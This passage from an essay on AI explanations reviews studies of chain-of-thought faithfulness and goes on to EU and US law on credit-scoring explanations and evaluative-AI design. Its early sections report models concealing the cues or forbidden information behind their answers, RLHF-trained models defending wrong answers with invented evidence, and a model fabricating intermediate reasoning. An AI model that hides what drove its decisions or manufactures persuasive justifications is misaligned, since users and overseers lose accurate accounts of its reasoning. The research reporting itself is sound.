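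In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, published results for 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their cues were facts about the user's own preferences. For example, a model might learn that the user is conservative before answering a question about a county vote on resettling refugees. The researchers checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. This is stricter than the usual test, because reasoning that merely mentions the preference doesn't count. They combined the two results:

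unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the preference and a fifth of those come with reasoning that includes this fact, the rate of unstated tailoring is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

The researchers placed the same cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. All 15 models stated their tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated its tailoring less often when it had to infer the user's preference from raw emails or browsing history than when it read a summary. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring between user messages and tools for only seven models.

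The exact rates depend on which language model judges the reasoning. A second judge gave higher rates for every model, but the main pattern held. Tailoring an opinion to a user is also different from deciding on a loan. Still, a bank's model would probably get an applicant's records through a tool, and the experiment suggests that its reasoning would then be less likely to include what had influenced it.

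### How people's ratings shape the reasons

These omissions may come partly from how developers use people's preferences in training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate responses or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking people about every response would cost too much. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

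Neither the raters nor the reward model has access to what the language model computed. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant partly because the application is informally worded, and it produces two possible explanations, one that includes the wording as a reason and one that gives only the ratio of debt to income. Raters trying to reward fair decisions will probably prefer the second, which sounds fairer because a loan officer shouldn't care about wording. The reward model learns to score such explanations higher, and training makes them more common, but the wording may still affect decisions as much as before.

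*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested whether a model acknowledges using information it was told not to use. The researchers gave a version of Llama 3.1 algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution to each one, and told it not to use the solution. To check whether the model used it anyway, they replaced the solution with one from an unrelated problem. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points lower without the real solution, so the model had relied on it. But the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

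The researchers then had a reward model choose the best of 16 responses to each problem. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model scored correct answers higher when they didn't mention the solution. That is a sensible way to enforce the instruction if responses accurately report whether they used the solution, but it also favours a response that used the solution without saying so over one that admitted it.

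Much of the rise in accuracy came from picking better answers generally, so it doesn't show that the chosen responses relied more heavily on the solution. Their advantage over responses produced without the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. Clearer evidence comes from a second task, in which the model had to fill in a pronoun for someone such as a toolmaker without relying on job stereotypes. Choosing the best of 16 responses increased the effect of the job title from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgments rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

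Ferreira and colleagues also proposed running each case again without the forbidden information and adding to the reward model's input whether the answer had changed. This reduced misleading explanations in their two tasks. The method requires developers to know in advance which information to remove, which is easy when it is a math book but harder when it includes everything that might influence a loan decision.

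Reward models can also favour a style of writing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found that RM-Mistral-7B preferred a friendlier tone that was more in line with the user, as well as more substantial qualities. But people's taste can't be the whole cause of unfaithful reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points after training that rewarded only correct answers and used no human ratings. Such training doesn't reward a model for reporting how it got the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored better than DeepSeek-V3, though, which suggests the opposite effect, so the effect of this kind of training remains unsettled.

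### Approval and correctness

An explanation that reads well might also help people recognise correct answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval and correctness rise together. They distinguished three rewards: whether the answer is correct, which is what developers want; whether people approve of it in the time they have; and the reward model's prediction of that approval. Training directly raises the predicted approval, and the other two rise only as far as they are correlated with it.

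The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the story answers, one built for the task and one built from people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people checked the code. Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

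| Training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The model that answered story questions had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was faulty.

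These results need a large caveat. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that the training had cut the stories short. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models hadn't received the stories at all, so they could score arguments only on how good they sounded. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training with general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

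The critics reran only this one setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also changed several things at once. When they used the newer model but kept the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full text accounted for most of the difference. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how often this happens in ordinary training.

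The two sets of results suggest that preference training can improve answers when the judge has the information to check them, but favours persuasive answers when the judge doesn't. Judges nearly always lack that information when a model explains its own decisions. They can check an answer about a story against the text, but have no equivalent source for whether an applicant's religion affected the model.

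### When other models reach the same answer

Preferences may still reflect something useful about an explanation. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any statement of the answer from one model's reasoning, gave the rest to other models, and checked whether they reached the same answer. On 100 medical calculation problems, average agreement between models rose from 25% with no reasoning to as much as 66% with shared reasoning.

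Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare then rated reasoning produced in four ways. They rated the kinds that led models to agree more often as clearer and easier to follow, and were more confident that they had understood them. Ratings were more closely related to agreement than to accuracy. However, four kinds of reasoning are too few to establish a correlation, and many participants lacked the expertise to do the calculations themselves.

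The link probably exists because clear reasoning is easier for both people and models to follow. But clear reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer, so agreement is an unreliable sign of correctness. The models sometimes agreed on the same mistake, even when the reasoning hadn't stated it. Pal and colleagues also trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and gave their reasoning to five others. With reasoning from a small DeepSeek model, agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With reasoning from a Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%.

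It is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. If Claude's reasoning about the debt-to-income ratio led five other models to refuse the same applicant, this would show that the reasoning supports a refusal, but not that Claude refused for that reason.

### Does written reasoning explain a decision?

In a paper first published in July 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that a language model's written reasoning doesn't explain its answer, at least not without further checks. In their view, a faithful explanation must identify all the important causes of an answer and correctly describe how they led to it. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, but its written reasoning is a single sequence of text, so it can easily leave out causes that mattered. For example, researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something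 like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that leaving something out is different from being unfaithful. Any short explanation of a large computation is incomplete, and a cue test counts one particular omission as a failure even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate. They therefore ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the cue test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. If it did, the model had been using the reasoning. By this standard, up to 60% of one small model's failures counted as faithful.

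They also measured how much of a cue's influence passes through the reasoning. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when there is no cue. Adding the cue but keeping the original reasoning might raise this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the cue but inserting the reasoning written with it might raise the 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. With the professor's hint, the small models in the main experiment showed an indirect effect on every task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore partly shaped the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

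That is a good argument against calling the reasoning decoration, but it doesn't help the reader. When a cue influences the reasoning without being mentioned, the reader gets an argument biased by something they can't see. Claude's two accounts of the debt ratio may be an example. In some cases, the model also invents part of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its internal workings showed that it had started from the 4 and made up an intermediate value that would lead there.

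Zaman and Srivastava's other main result has a similar limit, because it relies on sampling the reasoning repeatedly, while a refused applicant gets only one explanation. For one small model, at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor in almost 90% of cases. For the other two small models, the figure stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped with less obvious cues.

The AI evaluation organisation METR offers a different defence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), arguing that reasoning can be informative without being complete. METR treats the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as an account of its thinking. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, important steps have to appear there, and a developer looking for misbehaviour may find enough to act on. The two sides of the debate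 are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be informative in this way and support using them for monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and they recommend checking it with other methods as well.

This defence probably applies less to loan and hiring decisions than to hard mathematics. Karvonen and Marks suggest that models can easily produce a plausible justification for accepting or rejecting a résumé, so the factors that mattered needn't appear in the text. The reasoning can still affect such decisions. In one of their settings, asking models to reason first removed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points, but a bias returned when the instructions were to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

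*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best evidence that models' explanations contain real information. Other language models tried to predict what a model would do in related cases, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The results were similar when the predictors saw the chain of thought instead. This tests understanding rather than approval of the explanations, though the predictors were models, not people.

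An explanation could pass that test without mentioning that religion affected a loan decision. Income and debt would account for most approvals and refusals, so someone who knew only about those would usually predict correctly. A factor that shifts approval rates by 3.7 points would hardly change the predictor's score, but it could matter a lot to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Someone has to change the application and run the model again to find it.

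## A refused phone contract and the right to a meaningful explanation

Refused applicants usually can't rerun a company's model with one detail changed, so they depend on what the company tells them. European law gives them a right to some of this information. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. It began with a refused phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

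### A very good score and a refusal

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, known in the case as CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her.

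The company had told CK her score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

Suppose a score is the average of the points for age, address and time at that address, and someone gets 90, 15 and 90. Their score is 65, and each factor has equal weight. Knowing the weights doesn't tell this person that their address pulled the score down, or how the company turned an address into 15 points. The statement that the factors have equal weight may be true, but it is close to a placebic explanation.

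The 2019 ruling became final, but CK still got nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
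- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (for example, whether the ages 30 and 39 count the same)

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after it calculated CK's. CK could use other people's results to check whether the company had described its rule accurately.

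The score CK received indicated very good credit standing, but the actual assessment was that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts, and asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and how it produced their result. The GDPR also lets them contest such decisions and give their point of view, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this means that people can understand which of their data the company used and how. A company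 can't avoid this duty by pointing to its system's complexity.

This standard requires an explanation to be both faithful and understandable. The Court reached it partly by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance, while the English and German words can also refer to intelligibility. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be understandable as well as useful, relevant and important.

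A complex mathematical formula doesn't meet the standard on its own, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So the expert's second item would not have been enough for CK. Formulas can still be useful, though. In the French loan experiment, people who saw the full list of points and the pass mark answered more questions correctly overall than those who saw a Shapley chart or counterfactuals. The bank's letter could read "You scored 40 + 2 × 5 = 50 and needed 60", which seems concise and intelligible enough, unlike a printout of a random forest.

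The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept information about how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. This sounds like a counterfactual explanation, which many lenders would probably offer. But a single counterfactual covers only part of what a decision depends on, so CK might still not learn whether her sex had counted or whether the company had an old address for her. The suggestion would be more useful if companies had to show the effect of changing each piece of data they used, including any they would rather not mention.

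The Court addressed the mismatch between the score and the refusal by saying that CK could obtain the credit profile the operator had relied on. If that profile differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had told her, the company would have to explain the difference.

A company could not use trade secrecy as a general excuse for withholding information. If it considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case approach.

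The Court didn't approve or reject the expert's list item by item. It also didn't directly answer the Vienna court's question about whether an explanation must contain enough information for CK to check that it describes how the company really made the decision. People can check their own data under the general right of access, but they may still have to trust the company's account of how it used the data, or ask an authority to investigate.

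### How courts and regulators have applied the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers. It concluded that companies now face a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A general description of the scoring method will probably not be enough, and the explanation must address the individual's own case. The authority also warned that it could fine companies that failed to give people the required information or to cooperate with the authority.

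Some German courts have taken a similar line. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court held that credit agencies must explain which data affect a score, how, and with what weight, and it rejected trade secrecy as a defence. In November 2025, an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled against SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, in the case of a woman whose loan application was rejected after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had failed to explain the specific factors and weights behind the score. The court ordered the regional data protection authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose how, according to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

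Other courts have limited who can claim an explanation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may argue that its score was only one of the things an employee considered. LG München II (2025), another regional court decision, found that a credit agency did not have to explain its scoring because there was no automated decision. It also accepted trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's approach. Austria's highest administrative court, in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires an actual automated decision that significantly affects the person, not just the possibility of one.

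The same court ruled on the same day in June 2026 that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not the applicant's personal data. A man had asked for the statistical values that a credit agency had linked to his age and place of residence. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026), the court left open whether he could obtain them as part of an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). This matters because a score can depend heavily on figures about other people. If an agency gives an address 15 points because many people nearby have missed payments, the resident needs to know this to understand the score, even though the figure describes the neighbourhood.

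Germany has also added new scoring rules to its data protection act, which apply from November 2026. The consumer federation vzbv describes them in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, with more specific transparency requirements.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR right may not. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if an employee is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing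 people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

The organisation using the system owes this explanation. In a case like CK's, that would be the phone operator rather than the company that calculated the score. This makes sense because the operator knows how it used the score, although it may know little about how the score was calculated. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not expressly of its internal workings. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

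A 2026 amendment postponed many duties for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's markup, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended text keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the same delayed sections.

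Refused applicants may still have trouble using the right before December 2027. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that its scoring system isn't legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, which already includes credit scoring.

The exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. Read literally, this exemption could free a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps an old scoring system without major design changes. The GDPR right would still apply if the decision was fully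 automated.

### Notices in the United States

US lenders must give refused applicants an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. In it, they must state the principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them. The duty also covers decisions that an employee makes without a scoring system, so applicants don't need to prove that a machine refused them.

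The notice can contain much less than a European explanation, which must describe how the company used the data, according to the Court of Justice. Under the CFPB's official commentary, lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. They can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The bank could therefore write only "income" and "savings", leaving the applicant to guess how far each fell short.

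The commentary is stricter about faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The bureau used to apply these rules explicitly to AI. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) describes a circular in which the bureau told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, CFPB (2023), the bureau told them not to rely on the reasons in a sample form if these didn't reflect the real ones. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. US lenders must still give accurate principal reasons, but they no longer have explicit guidance from the bureau that this duty applies even when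 they use a complex model.

### Choosing a convenient truth

European and American rules both require explanations to be accurate, but a company can choose among several accurate explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider this a fundamental problem when the company and the recipient have opposing interests. Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most revealing explanation. But a bank that has refused a loan benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal.

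The bank can influence the explanation without saying anything false. It can choose the explanation method, and Bordt and colleagues got markedly different attributions when they ran four methods on one person's case with the same model and data. It can also choose the method's settings, such as how a counterfactual tool measures distance, and the background data, which can change the main reason given for a refusal.

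The fourth choice is the model itself. Suppose the bank considers replacing its formula with 0.5 × income + 3 × savings and a pass mark of 45. If most applicants have savings of about 16% of their income, both formulas approve people from an income of roughly 46,000 euros, so they make nearly the same decisions. Both also refuse the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5. The average applicant has 50 and 8. Compared with that average, the refused applicant scores 10 points lower for income and 6 lower for savings under the old formula, but 5 lower for income and 9 lower for savings under the new one. The bank's choice between two similarly accurate models therefore changes the main reason for the refusal from income to savings.

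Bordt and colleagues found the same effect in real data. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a case where they agreed. On German credit data with 20 inputs, a common kind of model had more than 100 possible counterfactuals for each person. When they generated varied counterfactuals for a typical applicant with one model, fewer than half also worked for another model.

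Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that an honest company could report. Their evidence shows that companies can manipulate explanations, but not that lenders do. A company that deals with the same people for years may also want a reputation for honesty. But as Bordt and colleagues point out, this encourages honest explanations only if someone can test them, and a refused applicant may never deal with the company again.

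Martens and colleagues list this kind of selection among seven faults that explanations can have, and they give an example of each from credit scoring.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation cites stable employment, which the model doesn't use |
| Irrelevant | It cites every available input, though most had no effect |
| Unstable | Two runs of SHAP give different sets of important inputs |
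| Incoherent | A customer with no technical background gets a SHAP explanation |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold |
| Unnecessary | It lists 100 inputs, though 200 dollars more income would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | It mentions income, job tenure and loan size but withholds that being male would have been enough |

Whether something is a fault can depend on who is judging. Revealing the income threshold may harm the bank, but the threshold is very similar to the information the Court of Justice suggested giving CK.

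A cherry-picked explanation, like the woman's loan letter, is the hardest kind for a recipient to detect. The letter also falls short of the European standard, because she can't tell from it which of her data the bank used.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking as giving any explanation other than the one that ranks first under the company's own criterion. One of their examples shows how easily a company can hide it. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros could get a loan in several ways. The one with the fewest changes is to earn 28,000 euros and be a man. The bank doesn't want to mention sex, so it looks for another respectable criterion and finds a standard measure of distance. By this measure, that option is 1.044 away from her current profile,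 while earning 26,000 euros, getting a permanent job and being a year older is 1.025 away. The bank can now send the second explanation and truthfully call it the closest.

### What an examiner would need to see

A natural reply is that the applicant doesn't have to detect any of this, because courts, regulators and auditors can. European data protection authorities already have the power to demand all the information they need, and companies can't keep trade secrets from them. To check a refusal and its explanation properly, an examiner would need at least:

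- the version of the model that made the decision, or unlimited access to test it
- the applicant's data exactly as the model received them
- the explanation method, its settings and random seed, the background data and the rule for choosing among explanations
- proof that the company settled these choices before it saw the results
- the explanations that the company generated but didn't send
- decisions about other people, like the scores that the expert in CK's case requested

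Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can test the model should ignore the company's explanations and investigate the decisions directly. For example, the examiner could change only the sex on 1,000 old applications and count how many decisions change. That would reveal the problem in the woman's case, whatever was in her letter. The examiner should also compare approval rates for men and women, since a model that never receives an applicant's sex can still use something correlated with it, such as part-time work. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how much such tests can reveal.

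Their advice seems right for finding discrimination, especially because the explanations are so hard to check. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors often couldn't recognise cherry-picked counterfactuals even with full access to the procedure. Ordinary differences between reasonable methods and settings often affected the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking did. An auditor who reproduces an explanation has shown only that the stated procedure can generate it, and the company may have picked that procedure afterwards. The researchers therefore want companies to fix the procedure in advance, use standard methods and make their results reproducible.

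A bank that had to fix its procedure in advance couldn't change its criterion for one awkward case, but it could still adopt a rule that hides the same thing every time. For instance, marking sex as unchangeable would keep it out of every letter, and an auditor who checked only whether the bank followed its procedure would find nothing wrong.

Explanations are still useful to the people who receive them even when the model has been tested. If an explanation lists the data used, an applicant will notice that the company has her address wrong, an error that an examiner running thousands of applications through the model won't notice. People may have to wait a long time for such an explanation if the company resists. CK won her case in October 2019, and when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, the court in Vienna still had to decide exactly what the company must tell her.

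## Showing evidence for and against instead of defending a recommendation

Doctors and loan officers who take advice from an AI system get explanations while they are still deciding, unlike a refused applicant, who gets one afterward and can use it only for an appeal or a new application. The usual tool recommends an option and gives reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that such reasons mainly persuade people to accept the recommendation, and proposes a design called evaluative AI. It shows evidence for and against each option the person considers, without recommending one.

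Miller compares the two designs to two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and lists the points for and against it. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The poll measured which friend people liked, not which one leads to better decisions.

### One skin lesion under both designs

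Suppose a doctor has to assign a skin lesion to one of seven categories. Under the usual design, the screen might display "basal cell carcinoma", a common skin cancer, and explain that the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. If the doctor suspected melanoma and asked why the system hadn't chosen it, the system would show the evidence against melanoma but not the evidence for it.

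In Miller's prototype of evaluative AI, the screen highlights three of the seven categories as likely and lets the doctor choose which to examine. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows the same supporting features, but also the evidence against it, which is that the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma before making the diagnosis.

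The design is meant to counter anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first answer one sees, and confirmation bias, which is looking mainly for evidence that supports an answer one already favours. A recommendation can encourage anchoring, and an explanation that only defends the recommendation can encourage confirmation bias.

In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people evidence against a diagnosis, but a weaker one for withholding the recommendation, because a system could show both.

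### Earlier designs that made people think first

Researchers had already tried delaying the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each by its carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. Two groups saw the suggestions immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was unsure. Of three other groups, one had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions, one had to make their own choice first, and one had to click a button to see them. A sixth group had no AI.

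The three think-first designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people still sometimes followed the AI when they would have done better alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance the most, so a hospital that chose its tools by satisfaction ratings would probably reject them. The designs most helped people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, so they may help a tired doctor less.

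Miller credits these designs with getting people to engage, but objects that the system still explains only its own answer, just after a delay.

### What designers still choose

Removing the recommendation leaves designers with the question of what counts as evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log ( P(x | h) / P(x | not h) )

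Here h is an option, such as "this applicant will default", and x is a fact about the case. The top of the fraction is how common that fact is when the option is true, and the bottom is how common it is otherwise. A positive result supports the option and a negative one counts against it.

Suppose a loan officer is considering an applicant with savings of 5,000 euros and an income of 40,000. Among the bank's past customers, 30% of those who defaulted and 15% of those who repaid had similar savings, so the savings have a weight of log(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 in favour of default. About 20% of defaulters and 25% of repayers had a similar income, so the income has a weight of log(0.20/0.25) = −0.22, which favours repayment. The total is +0.47, so the evidence as a whole favours default.

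But if only 5% of customers default, this evidence raises the applicant's risk to just 8%, assuming the two facts are independent. A screen that showed the evidence without the default rate could lead the officer to refuse someone who would very probably repay. The problem didn't arise in Le and colleagues' experiment because they balanced their data so that every option was equally common.

The design adds less when there are only two options, as in the loan case. Evidence for default is then also evidence against repayment, so the officer gets something like an ordinary feature attribution without the recommendation. Officers could recover much of the recommendation by adding up the bars, as the students in the CoAX interviews did.

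For images, designers must first decide which features the system can use as evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that does this for skin cancer. *Domain 2*, the materials for a study of skin cancer diagnosis, lists seven features, including reddish structures, whitish veils and hair. Three of the seven are kinds of irregular pigmentation, and two of those have the same name. A sign missing from the list can't appear as evidence for or against a diagnosis. Le and colleagues say that a clinician should disregard dense hair even if the model gives it a high weight, but this works only if the clinician notices.

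Someone also sets the cut-off for the shortlist. Miller suggests highlighting the options that are almost as probable as the most likely one, which would leave a rare but dangerous disease unhighlighted.

### Whether people make better decisions

The usual design does have the weakness Miller describes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations made people follow the advice more often overall, but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

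Le and colleagues ran the most favourable test of the alternative. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high, using six features such as location and age. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, also without the prediction.

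| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability people give an answer and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so confident mistakes raise the score the most. People who saw evidence on all three prices did significantly better than both other groups and took no longer. The comparison with the second group suggests that hiding the prediction is not enough, since people found it hard to use evidence without knowing which price it supported.

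The fall in reliance on wrong predictions is large, but its value depends on how often the model is wrong. The third group gave the model's answer 21 percentage points less often than the first when it was wrong, and 7 points less often when it was right. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had then chosen the correct price, people would choose correctly more often with the recommendation if the model was right more than about 76% of the time, as many useful models are.

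Evidence can also mislead people when there is no recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up study who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". Showing evidence for and against doesn't prevent it when the model is wrong about which price the evidence supports.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from showing evidence for and against. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. The evidence came from SHAP values, shown as bars and in words. Participants earned up to £6 extra for accuracy.

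| Help | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person are too few to measure accuracy well. Still, the group that could request the evidence, which came closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score. It was not far from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Only 63% of this group opened the evidence every time. When participants described how they had decided, this group mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with about three for those without AI, so the design may have led people to think less about the case. Kornowicz didn't measure reliance on wrong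 advice.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues gave people three options and displayed some of the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz gave them two options and hid the evidence behind buttons. Giving people control over the evidence is central to Miller's proposal, but that control also lets them ignore the evidence.

### Different mistakes with the same accuracy

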